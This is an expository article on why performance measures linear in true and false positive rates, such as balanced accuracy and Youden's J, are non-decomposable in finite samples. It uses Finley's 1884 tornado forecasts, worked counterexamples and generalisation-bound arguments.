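# Performance measures linear in true and false positive rates: why they are non-decomposable, and what that costs in finite samples

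## What are decomposable losses, and what are true and false positive rates?

Binary classification means sorting cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. A classifier is a rule that uses a case's description to label it positive or negative. The positive class is usually the one people are looking for, and often the rarer one. To train or evaluate a classifier, people summarize its mistakes on a set of labelled cases in a single number. The most familiar is the error rate, the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. Other measures combine the true positive rate (TPR), the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of actual negatives that it labels positive.

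The error rate is an average over all cases. The true and false positive rates are each an average over only one class, and the size of that class isn't known until the data are collected. This matters because the simplest results in statistical learning theory, which studies how well a classifier's performance on a sample predicts its performance on new cases, apply to averages over all cases.

### Losses that are averages over examples

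An example is a pair (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its true label, +1 or −1. The theory usually assumes that the n examples in a sample are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same probability distribution and none influences another. Any performance measure then has a population value, which is its value on the true distribution, and a sample value, which is its value on the n examples. People care about the population value but can compute only the sample value.

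A loss is a measure for which lower is better. It is decomposable if its sample value has the form

L_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(h, xₙ, yₙ)],

where h is the classifier and ℓ is a function, fixed before anyone sees the data, that depends on one example at a time. The population value L(h) is the expected value of ℓ on a fresh example. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, puts the condition in terms of calculation: each individual loss can be worked out independently of the others. *Online and Stochastic Gradient Methods for Non-decomposable Loss Functions* (2014) draws the same line, with the hinge loss as its example of a loss that is a sum over data points.

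Most practical work uses one of four decomposable losses. They apply to classifiers that compute a real-valued score f(x) and return its sign as the label. If y is the true label, the product y·f(x) is positive when the predicted label is right, and large when the score is also far from zero. The table gives the term that each loss assigns to one example, and its value for two examples with score 0.5, one truly positive and one truly negative.

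| Loss | Term for one example | y = +1, f(x) = 0.5 | y = −1, f(x) = 0.5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if y·f(x) ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Exponential | exp(−y·f(x)) | 0.607 | 1.649 | 1.128 |
| Cross-entropy | ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.724 |

The average 0-1 loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))) converts the score to a probability. The hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses are mostly used as surrogates: training minimises them instead of the measure of interest because they are smooth or convex and the 0-1 loss is neither. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025)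 notes that practitioners often judge models by accuracy but rarely optimise it directly.

For all four losses, adding a third example to the two in the table adds one term to the sum and leaves the existing terms unchanged. The divisor goes from 2 to 3, but it is the sample size, which doesn't depend on the examples' labels.

### The standard generalisation argument

The usual proof that a classifier with a low sample loss also has a low population loss runs in three steps. It begins with a single classifier, chosen before anyone has seen the data. The terms ℓ(h, xᵢ, yᵢ) are then independent random variables, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their sum can stray from its expectation. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, if X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, each Xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and S is their sum, then for every t > 0

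P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

For a loss with terms between 0 and 1, setting t = nε turns this into a statement about the average:

P(|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 examples, the chance that the sample error rate differs from the population error rate by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2·exp(−5), or about 1.3%. The 0-1 loss always meets the boundedness condition. The other three losses meet it, after rescaling, only if the scores are bounded.

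Training spoils this first step. A learning algorithm picks its classifier by looking at the sample, so the terms for the chosen classifier are no longer independent, and their average tends to flatter it. The remedy is to prove that sample values are close to population values for all classifiers in the class at once, a property known as uniform convergence. For a class of N classifiers the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 2N·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

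|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

The bound grows slowly with the number of classifiers because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 for one classifier and 0.030 for a million.

Infinite classes, such as all linear rules, call for a different measure of size. Rademacher complexity is the usual choice. Toss a fair coin σᵢ, worth +1 or −1, for each example, and let R be the expected value of the largest (1/n)·Σσᵢℓ(h, xᵢ, yᵢ) that any classifier in the class attains. A class rich enough to match random signs has a large R, and a class that cannot do so has a small one. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

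L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample and swaps examples between the two. Coin tosses decide which examples to swap, and each swap flips the sign of only one term in the difference of the sums.

The last step concerns the empirical minimiser ĥ, the classifier in the class with the lowest sample loss. Let h* be the one with the lowest population loss, and suppose that sample and population values differ by at most ε across the class. Then

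L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The excess risk of ĥ, the gap between its population loss and the lowest in the class, is therefore at most 2ε. This chain of inequalities needs only uniform convergence, so it would hold for any measure. The steps before it, however, need a sum of independent terms in which each example's weight (here 1/n) is fixed in advance.

A more general inequality does without the sum. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, a set of lecture notes, presents it as the bounded differences inequality; it also goes by the name of McDiarmid's inequality. In words, if a quantity depends on many independent inputs, and changing any single input can move it only a little, then the quantity is very likely to be close to its expected value. In symbols, let Z = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) with independent inputs, and suppose that changing the i-th input alone never changes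 g by more than cᵢ. Then for every λ ≥ 0

P(Z − E[Z] ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−2λ² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

and the same bound holds for deviations downwards. An average of terms between 0 and 1 has cᵢ = 1/n, which gives exp(−2nλ²), just as Hoeffding's inequality does. McDiarmid's inequality also does work inside the Rademacher argument. The largest gap between sample and population value over a whole class is not an average of anything, yet replacing one example moves it by at most 1/n. One condition is easy to overlook: the constants cᵢ have to hold for every possible data set, freakish ones with hardly any positives included.

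### Finley's tornadoes

The true and false positive rates came into use in assessing forecasts through a dispute about tornado forecasting, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts in detail. In July 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a forecasting experiment. From March to May of that year, he had declared, usually twice a day, whether conditions were favourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Pooled over the three months, his forecasts give the following counts.

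| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

This table is called a confusion matrix. Its cells count the true positives (TP = 28), the false positives or false alarms (FP = 72), the false negatives or misses (FN = 23) and the true negatives (TN = 2,680). The column totals are the class counts, n₊ = 51 and n₋ = 2,752. We treat the 2,803 forecasts as an i.i.d. sample for convenience, although neighbouring districts share their weather. The arithmetic does not depend on this assumption.

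Finley scored his forecasts by the share that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored 2,752/2,803, or 98.2%. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes an earlier letter in *Science*, signed only "G.", which made the same point that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still score 95%.

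The two rates treat the columns of the table separately:

TPR = TP/n₊ = 28/51 = 0.549

FPR = FP/n₋ = 72/2,752 = 0.026

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reports the same two figures under their meteorological names, hit rate and false alarm rate. Medicine calls the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity, and machine learning often calls the TPR recall. The population TPR is the probability that the classifier predicts "positive" given that the case is positive, and the population FPR is the probability that it predicts "positive" given that the case is negative. Both rates differ from the share of tornado forecasts that were not followed by a tornado, which was 72 out of 100. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calls that share the false alarm ratio.

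The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce joined the dispute in November 1884 with a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce imagined that an "infallible witness" answers a fraction i of the questions, and that an utterly ignorant one answers the rest, saying "tornado" with some fixed frequency j whatever the weather. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, reproduces the equations that follow. Among the occasions with a tornado, the infallible witness gets a fraction i right and the ignorant one adds lucky hits, so that TPR = i + (1 − i)·j. Among the quiet occasions only the ignorant witness ever says "tornado", so that FPR = (1 − i)·j. Subtracting one from the other leaves

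i = TPR − FPR.

For Finley this comes to 0.523. His record looks like that of someone who knows the answer on 52% of occasions and says "tornado" on about 5.5% of the others. A forecaster who always says "no" has a TPR and an FPR of 0, and therefore scores 0.

W. J. Youden proposed the same formula for diagnostic tests in 1950, and outside meteorology it bears his name. Youden's J, or the Peirce skill score, is one member of a family. A linear rate measure is any measure of the form

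a·TPR − b·FPR + c,

with fixed constants a, b and c. Youden's J has a = b = 1 and c = 0. Balanced accuracy, (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, has all three constants equal to one half. Since it equals (J + 1)/2, it always ranks classifiers in the same order as J; Finley's balanced accuracy is 0.761 and that of the ignoramus is 0.5. *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (2021) counts balanced accuracy, under the name AM, among the measures of its title, the reason being that n₊ and n₋ depend on the labels of the whole sample.

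In 1885, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle complained that Peirce's score "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled", and the 72 false alarms in 100 warnings seem to support him. Ebert and Milne reply that a forecaster's job is to fit the predictions to the weather, so the denominators should be the numbers of actual events and non-events. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of the forecaster's skill, but the score doesn't tell a farmer who has just heard a warning how likely a tornado is. That probability is 28% here, and it changes with the frequency of tornadoes even if the forecaster's true and false positive rates stay the same.

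### Why people use the rates, and what the rates assume about costs

When one class is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how a classifier does on the other class. By contrast, the population TPR and FPR don't change when the mix of positives and negatives changes, as long as the classifier behaves as before within each class. The same is true of every linear rate measure. Balanced accuracy, for example, is the accuracy the classifier would have if positives and negatives were equally common.

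*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent argument for J that goes beyond this invariance. It considers classifiers called "judges", often language models themselves, that label another model's answers as, say, violating a safety policy or not, so that models can be compared by how often they violate it. If the true share of violations is x, the judge reports a share of TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x), so a true difference of Δx between two models appears as (TPR − FPR)·Δx, shrunk by the factor J. In one of the paper's cases, with 8.3% violations among 1,000 answers, a judge with a TPR of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92 has higher accuracy than one with a TPR of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85 (0.90 against 0.85), but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81).

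They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of them, and accuracy did so in 67.5%. The simulated task is the one from which they derive J, so the result is weak evidence about other uses of a classifier. Even in this task, how well a judge ranks the models depends on sampling noise in the reported shares as well as on J.

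A serious objection to many other uses is that a measure combining two kinds of error in one number fixes their relative weight, which may not suit the decision at hand. Youden wrote that the index treats false positives as being as undesirable as false negatives. *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* likewise describes J as giving the two equal weight. J does weight the two error rates equally, but it generally doesn't weight single errors equally, because one more miss lowers J by 1/n₊ and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/n₋. In Finley's table, a missed tornado therefore lowers J as much as 2,752/51, or about 54, false alarms.

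Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, works this out in general. Let π be the class proportion, the probability that an example is positive (called the prevalence in medicine). Choosing a test's threshold to maximise J is equivalent to minimising expected cost when a missed positive is assumed to be (1 − π)/π times as costly as a false positive. A miss therefore counts three times as much as a false positive if 25% of patients have the disease, but only a third as much if 75% have it. Smits doubts that anybody's preferences behave like this. For example, an oncologist does not think a missed lung cancer is less serious in men just because the disease is more common among them.

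The assumption can fail badly in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery when that probability reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless operations for each cancer properly treated. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, so a missed cancer would count in J as much as 460/434, or 1.06, needless operations. If the model's probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximises J is the prevalence, here 49%, so a woman with a 40% chance of cancer would get the conservative operation.

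The built-in weights are sometimes roughly what people want. Ebert and Milne consider the Peirce score's heavy penalty for misses a merit when events are rare and severe, but concede that it would be a liability if severe events were common. Smits allows that J makes sense for screening when the disease is rare and a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor. Returning to accuracy doesn't avoid the difficulty, because accuracy also has built-in weights. Flores and colleagues show that it corresponds to equal costs for the two kinds of error, which they regard as seldom justified. Even so, in 2024 more than half of the papers they surveyed from ICML, a large machine learning conference, used it. Peirce seems to have distinguished skill from usefulness, since according to Murphy his 1884 note also contains a formula for the average profit per prediction.

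The objection applies more to J and balanced accuracy as default choices than to linear rate measures in general, because the constants a and b can be chosen freely. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalised Youden index that weights sensitivity and specificity according to costs and prevalence. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless operation, the appropriate ratio of a to b is 9·π/(1 − π), or about 8.5, which requires a value for π. Someone who knows the cost of each miss and each false alarm can instead average the costs over all n examples. This average, (cost of a miss × FN + cost of a false alarm × FP)/n, is a decomposable loss.

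## In what sense is a linear combination of the two rates non-decomposable?

Youden's J weights each miss by 1/n₊ and each false alarm by 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples in the sample. These counts aren't known until the labels are, so the sample value of J, unlike an average cost per example, isn't an average of fixed terms. But if we know the true class proportion π, we can write the population value of J as the expectation of an ordinary reweighted loss. The same holds for balanced accuracy and every other linear rate measure, which explains why some researchers call these measures non-decomposable and others call them linear.

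### The merging test

Suppose that a measure is decomposable, so that its value on any sample is the average of terms ℓ(h, xᵢ, yᵢ). Take a sample A with n_A examples and a sample B with n_B examples, and pool them. The sum of the terms over the pooled sample is the sum over A plus the sum over B, and therefore

L_{A+B}(h) = [n_A·L_A(h) + n_B·L_B(h)] / (n_A + n_B).

For any ℓ, the value on the merged sample must equal the size-weighted average of the values on the separate samples. A measure that breaks this rule for even one pair of samples cannot be an average of fixed terms. Balanced accuracy breaks it for the following pair.

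| | Set A | Set B | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled correctly | 5 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 86 of 100 |
| Negatives labelled correctly | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TPR | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1 − FPR | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Accuracy on the merged set is the average of its values on the two sets, weighted by their sizes. Balanced accuracy is 0.70 on each set, so any average of the two values is 0.70, but it is 0.86 on the merged set.

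This happens because each rate is averaged across the samples with its own weights. The merged TPR is an average of 0.50 and 0.90 weighted by the numbers of positives, 10 and 90, so it is close to 0.90. The merged value of 1 − FPR is an average of 0.90 and 0.50 weighted by the numbers of negatives, 90 and 10, so it is also close to 0.90. Neither set of weights is proportional to the sample sizes.

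Balanced accuracy remains non-decomposable even if the terms can depend on the sample size, which is usually known in advance and is twice as large for the merged set. Suppose we split the same 200 examples into two new sets of 100, each with 50 positives (43 right) and 50 negatives (43 right). Balanced accuracy is 0.86 on both sets, so the two values add up to 1.72, whereas the values for A and B added up to 1.40, although the examples and predictions haven't changed. If each term depended only on its own example and the sample size, moving examples between sets of equal size could not change the total.

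The size of the violation has a simple formula. Let w be the share of all examples that come from A, u the share of all positives that do, and v the share of all negatives that do. For the measure a·TPR − b·FPR + c, the merged value minus the size-weighted average is

a·(u − w)·(TPR_A − TPR_B) − b·(v − w)·(FPR_A − FPR_B).

In the example, w = 0.5, u = 0.1 and v = 0.9, and each of the two terms contributes 0.08, for a total of 0.16. If both sets have the same class proportions, then u = v = w and the violation is zero. For example, suppose set C contains 20 positives (18 classified correctly) and 180 negatives (162 classified correctly), so that 10% of it is positive, as in A. The balanced accuracy of C is 0.90, and that of A and C merged is (23/30 + 243/270)/2, or 0.833, which equals the size-weighted average (100·0.70 + 200·0.90)/300. The violation is also zero if the classifier has the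 same two rates in both sets. Random samples from one population generally differ in both class proportions and rates, but the differences shrink as the samples grow.

The test also works in the other direction. If a measure has a value on every sample and passes the test for every pair of samples, we can split any sample into single examples, and the measure on that sample is the average of its values on those examples. This argument fails for balanced accuracy because a sample of one example has either no positives or no negatives, so one of the rates is 0/0.

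### The same measure as a reweighted loss

The population rates are conditional probabilities, so

TPR = P(h(x) = +1 and y = +1) / π, and FPR = P(h(x) = +1 and y = −1) / (1 − π).

The probability of an event is the expectation of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. Hence

a·TPR − b·FPR + c = E[r(h, x, y)],

where r depends on one example at a time. It equals c + a/π for a positive that the classifier labels positive, c − b/(1 − π) for a negative that it labels positive, and c for anything that it labels negative. Narasimhan, Kar and Jain (2015), in *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, use the identity in this form: they multiply the reward for a correct label by 1/π on positives and by 1/(1 − π) on negatives, and the expected rewards are then the true positive and true negative rates. Since a·TPR equals a minus a times the miss rate, the same measure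 is also a + c minus the expected value of a loss that charges a/π for each miss and b/(1 − π) for each false alarm.

If π is known, these weights are constants fixed before the data arrive, and the loss is decomposable. Suppose Finley had known from long climate records that tornadoes occur on exactly 51 in 2,803 occasions. For Youden's J, each hit would then count 54.96 and each false alarm −1.02. The average over his forecasts would be (28·54.96 − 72·1.02)/2,803, or 0.523, the same as before.

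The agreement is exact only because the assumed π equals the observed share. The usual sample value replaces π in this average with π̂ = n₊/n, which depends on every label in the sample. One more tornado that spring would have changed the contribution of each of Finley's 28 hits to the TPR from 1/51 to 1/52. This change is small, but the number of tornadoes can vary by much more than one. With 2,803 independent occasions and a π of 1.8%, the standard deviation of n₊ is about 7, or 14% of its expected value, and the weights on the positives vary by a similar proportion.

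On an unusual sample, the versions with known and estimated π can be far apart. Suppose that π is known to be 0.1. In balanced accuracy a correct positive then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a correct negative 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The average is 0.70 on set A and 4.08 on set B, although the population value can never exceed 1. On the merged set it is 2.39, halfway between, as the merging test requires. Set B, with 90 positives among 100 examples, would be an almost impossible draw from such a population, but it shows what fixed weights involve. They make the measure additive, and they also let its sample value leave the range from 0 to 1. Division by the actual class counts keeps each rate within the range and destroys the additivity. (Which version is closer to the population value on typical samples is a separate, statistical question.)

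Accuracy equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR), so its weights on the rates change with π, while its weights on examples are constant. Balanced accuracy has constant weights on the rates, which makes its weights on examples change with π.

### Linear in the rates or linear in the confusion matrix

Much of the theoretical literature divides the four counts in the confusion matrix by the sample size n, so that the entries tp, fp, fn and tn are shares of the whole sample. A linear function of these shares with fixed coefficients is decomposable, because each example falls into exactly one cell and contributes that cell's coefficient to the average. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Performance Measures* (2015) describes all "loss-based" measures as linear functions of the confusion matrix.

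Being linear in the rates is a different property, because each rate is a ratio of shares: TPR = tp/(tp + fn) and FPR = fp/(fp + tn). Over a common denominator, balanced accuracy becomes

(2·tp·tn + tp·fp + tn·fn) / (2·(tp + fn)·(tn + fp)).

This is a ratio of two quadratic expressions with no common factor. When the four shares can vary freely, balanced accuracy is therefore a more complicated function of them than the F-measure, whose common version, 2·tp/(2·tp + fp + fn), is a ratio of linear expressions.

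For a single distribution, though, the four shares cannot vary freely. Whatever the classifier does, tp + fn = π and fp + tn = 1 − π. Both factors in the denominator become constants, and balanced accuracy simplifies to

1 − fn/(2π) − fp/(2(1 − π)).

Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015) give an equivalent expression in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*. They say in their introduction that such metrics don't break down into losses on individual observations, and they later let the coefficients depend on the distribution. When the coefficients can do so, balanced accuracy is linear and simpler than the F-measure, whose denominator still depends on the classifier.

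### Two meanings of one word

In the sample sense, a measure is non-decomposable if its value on a set of examples is not a sum or average of values for the individual examples. Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, define the word this way and list balanced accuracy among their metrics. They add that non-decomposable metrics are often desirable because they allow a non-linear trade-off between the entries of the confusion matrix. This reason doesn't apply to balanced accuracy, which trades misses against false alarms at a constant rate on a given distribution.

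In the population sense, a measure is non-decomposable if, for a given distribution, it is not the expectation of any per-example term, even one whose weights depend on π. Linear rate measures are decomposable in this sense. The matching test mixes classifiers instead of samples, with a coin toss deciding which of two classifiers labels each case. The mixture's TPR and FPR lie halfway between those of the two classifiers, and so does any linear rate measure. The G-mean, √(TPR·(1 − FPR)), need not lie halfway. It is 0 for a classifier that always answers "positive" and for one that always answers "negative", but 0.5 for their mixture.

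The two senses differ in whether the weights may depend on π. Balanced accuracy would still fail the merging test if sets A and B were the complete populations of two clinics, because no single set of weights suits both.

Authors seldom explain in what sense a linear combination of the two rates is non-decomposable. Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal (2014), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, define a non-decomposable measure as one that is not "a sum or expectation of losses on individual examples", and they include balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is not a sum of such losses, since the sample rates in their formulas are divided by an estimated class proportion. But it fails to be an expectation only if π may not appear in the loss. They mention an earlier proof by Menon and others that expresses balanced accuracy through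 a cost-sensitive error, which is an expectation. Narasimhan, Kar and Jain more safely call their measures non-decomposable "over the dataset", which is consistent with the reweighting identity in their paper.

Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, do not use the word "non-decomposable" in their main text. They study ratios of linear combinations of the population shares of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. They let the constants depend on the distribution, so balanced accuracy is linear, as accuracy is; the F-measure is not. Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, also classify balanced accuracy as linear, but only over the confusion matrices that are possible under a given distribution.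 Since they equate linear measures with expectations of a loss, balanced accuracy is decomposable by their criterion.

Both descriptions can occur on one page. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) gives a balanced 0-1 loss, with errors weighted by the inverse of the class proportions, as an example of a linear metric. Its next example lists the balanced error rate among general functions of the confusion matrix, written with sums of entries in the denominators. For two classes these are the same quantity, after correcting the printed formula, which swaps the two denominators by mistake.

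Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, say that balanced accuracy and related metrics depart from the usual framework of a single expected loss, and they treat all of them as ratios of two expected losses. Balanced accuracy fits this scheme only if the weights contain π, but then the denominator is constant and the ratio reduces to a single expected loss.

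Dembczyński, Kotłowski and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency Analysis for Binary Classification Revisited*, call a metric non-decomposable if it isn't a simple average over examples. They distinguish population utility, which is the metric applied to the population confusion matrix (in effect, a single test set of infinite size), from expected test utility, which is the metric's expected value over test sets of a given size n. They note that the difference is irrelevant for metrics that are linear in the confusion matrix.

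Balanced accuracy is an intermediate case. Consider a classifier that labels each case without looking at the others. Given the labels, the positives in the test set are a random sample of all positives, so the expected sample TPR equals the population TPR. The same reasoning applies to the FPR, so the two utilities are equal as long as both classes are present. They differ when the classifier can look at the whole test set before it labels anything. Suppose that π = 0.2, but that the cases in one large test set have an average probability of 0.4 of being positive. About 40% of the set will be positive, so a classifier tuned to it should give a missed positive less weight than π = 0.2 implies. For accuracy, no such adjustment ever helps. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that, for classifiers that apply a threshold to the probability of a positive, the gap between the two utilities shrinks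 roughly like 1/√n for a wide range of metrics, including balanced accuracy.

Decomposability also depends on what counts as an example. Suppose a program attaches several tags to each document, and we compute the F-measure over each document's tags and then average over documents. As Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, this is a sum of losses on individual examples, even though the loss on each document is not a sum over its tags. Similarly, the plain average of balanced accuracy over many clinics is decomposable over clinics. On sets A and B this average is 0.70. It is a legitimate measure, but it measures something different from the balanced accuracy for all patients together, which is 0.86.

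### The best classifier

The reweighting identity also shows which classifier maximises a linear rate measure. Let η(x) be the probability that a case with description x is positive. If the classifier labels such a case positive, the expected change in the measure, per case, is

a·η(x)/π − b·(1 − η(x))/(1 − π).

If it labels the case negative, the change is 0. Each case can be settled separately, so the best rule answers "positive" exactly when this expression is at least 0. For positive a and b, this means

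η(x)/(1 − η(x)) ≥ (b/a)·π/(1 − π),

or equivalently η(x) ≥ b·π/(b·π + a·(1 − π)). For balanced accuracy and Youden's J, where a = b, the threshold is π itself. Koyejo and colleagues reach the same threshold for balanced accuracy from a general theorem about ratios. Accuracy corresponds to a = π and b = 1 − π, which gives the familiar threshold of one half.

Finley's record illustrates the two thresholds. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.85% (23 of 2,703) of his other forecasts. If these shares are the true probabilities, the threshold for J is 1.8%, which lies between them. A forecaster who knew only which of the two groups an occasion belonged to would therefore maximise J by forecasting as Finley did. The threshold for accuracy is 50%. Both shares are below it, so the same forecaster would maximise accuracy by never forecasting a tornado, as Gilbert observed.

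For a learning algorithm that estimates η, the target therefore also depends on a second unknown, π, which is not needed for accuracy. But this dependence is partly a matter of how one describes the rule. By Bayes' theorem, the inequality above is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of at least b/a, where the likelihood ratio compares how common x is among positives with how common it is among negatives. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) states the optimal rule for balanced accuracy this way, without π, as a likelihood ratio of at least 1.

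If a medical test gives a positive result for 60% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it, the likelihood ratio is 3 after a positive result and 0.5 after a negative one.

| π | η after a positive result | η after a negative result | Best rule for balanced accuracy | Best rule for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.010 | follow the test | always "healthy" |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.333 | follow the test | follow the test |
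| 0.90 | 0.964 | 0.818 | follow the test | always "ill" |

The threshold for balanced accuracy moves from 0.02 to 0.90, but the probabilities move with it, so the rule stays the same. The rule for accuracy changes because its threshold stays fixed while the probabilities move. A method that estimated the likelihood ratio directly would therefore not need π to maximize balanced accuracy. Most standard methods estimate η instead, so their users must supply π or an estimate of it.

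*On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proved that two simple methods reach the best possible balanced accuracy in the limit of infinite data, under mild conditions on the distribution. One applies a threshold determined from the data to a suitable estimate of η, and the other minimises a loss balanced with weights from the data. Koyejo and colleagues explain why this works, using a weighted error that gives weight 1 − π to a miss and π to a false alarm. A classifier's shortfall in balanced accuracy is its excess weighted error divided by 2π(1 − π). At Finley's tornado frequency, this division multiplies the excess by 28, so an excess of 0.001 in the weighted error becomes a shortfall of 0.028 in balanced accuracy.

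Mao and colleagues object that such results give no rate of convergence and apply only when the algorithm can choose among all possible classifiers. If it can choose only among linear rules, for example, the rule that thresholds η at π may not be available, and the best available rule may be quite different. This objection counts against methods built on the threshold but does not affect the reweighting identity. The identity holds for every classifier, so within any class, the classifier with the highest population value of a linear rate measure also has the lowest expected reweighted loss.

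## Where does the standard generalisation proof fail, and how is it repaired?

The first two of the standard proof's three steps fail for the true and false positive rates because the weights 1/n₊ and 1/n₋ are random. Treating the observed labels as fixed repairs the proof. The positives and negatives then form two independent samples of known size, and the standard proof applies to each.

### The steps that break

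The sample TPR is a sum of n terms, one per example. The term is 1/n₊ for a positive that the classifier labels positive, where n₊ is the number of positives in the sample, and 0 for every other example. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent terms, but these are dependent because they share the denominator n₊. In a sample of two examples, if the first term is 1, the first example must be the only positive, so the second term is 0.

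A constant denominator would avoid this. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (2024) estimates the FPR of the best possible classifier from labels that are probabilities. One of its estimators divides by n times the known probability of a negative, so Hoeffding's inequality applies immediately. The equivalent for the TPR is the reweighted version with a known π, but a bound for that version does not directly apply to the TPR computed from a confusion matrix.

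McDiarmid's inequality requires only a limit on the effect of changing one example, so it can apply to quantities that aren't sums. Suppose a classifier labels k of the n₊ positives correctly.

- Replacing a correctly labelled positive with a missed one, or the reverse, moves the TPR by exactly 1/n₊.
- Replacing a missed positive with a negative raises the TPR from k/n₊ to k/(n₊ − 1). The rise is k/(n₊(n₊ − 1)), which is at most 1/n₊ because k is at most n₊ − 1.
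- Replacing a correctly labelled positive with a negative lowers the TPR by (n₊ − k)/(n₊(n₊ − 1)), again at most 1/n₊.
- Replacing a negative with a positive moves the TPR by at most 1/(n₊ + 1), and replacing a negative with another negative leaves it unchanged.

In a sample with 500 positives, no replacement can therefore move the TPR by more than 0.002. Unfortunately, McDiarmid's constants also have to hold for samples with a single positive. Replacing that positive can move the TPR from 1 to 0. Any of the n examples could be the lone positive, so every constant cᵢ equals 1 and the bound on the probability of a deviation of λ is exp(−2λ²/n). With n = 50,000 and λ = 1, the largest deviation possible, the bound is 0.99996, which tells us nothing. (Samples without any positives are worse still, because their TPR is 0/0.)

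The Rademacher argument for infinite classes fails for a related reason. Swapping an example with one from the imaginary second sample can do more than flip the sign of one term. For example, if the classifier correctly labels 3 of the 4 positives in the real sample and 2 of the 5 in the imaginary one, the TPRs are 3/4 and 2/5. Swapping a correctly labelled positive from the real sample with a negative from the imaginary one changes the TPRs to 2/3 and 3/6. Each remaining correct positive in the real sample now contributes 1/3 instead of 1/4, and each correct positive already in the imaginary sample contributes 1/6 instead of 1/5. The swap is still valid because both samples come from the same distribution, but the difference between the TPRs is no longer the sum of terms with random signs that the argument requires.

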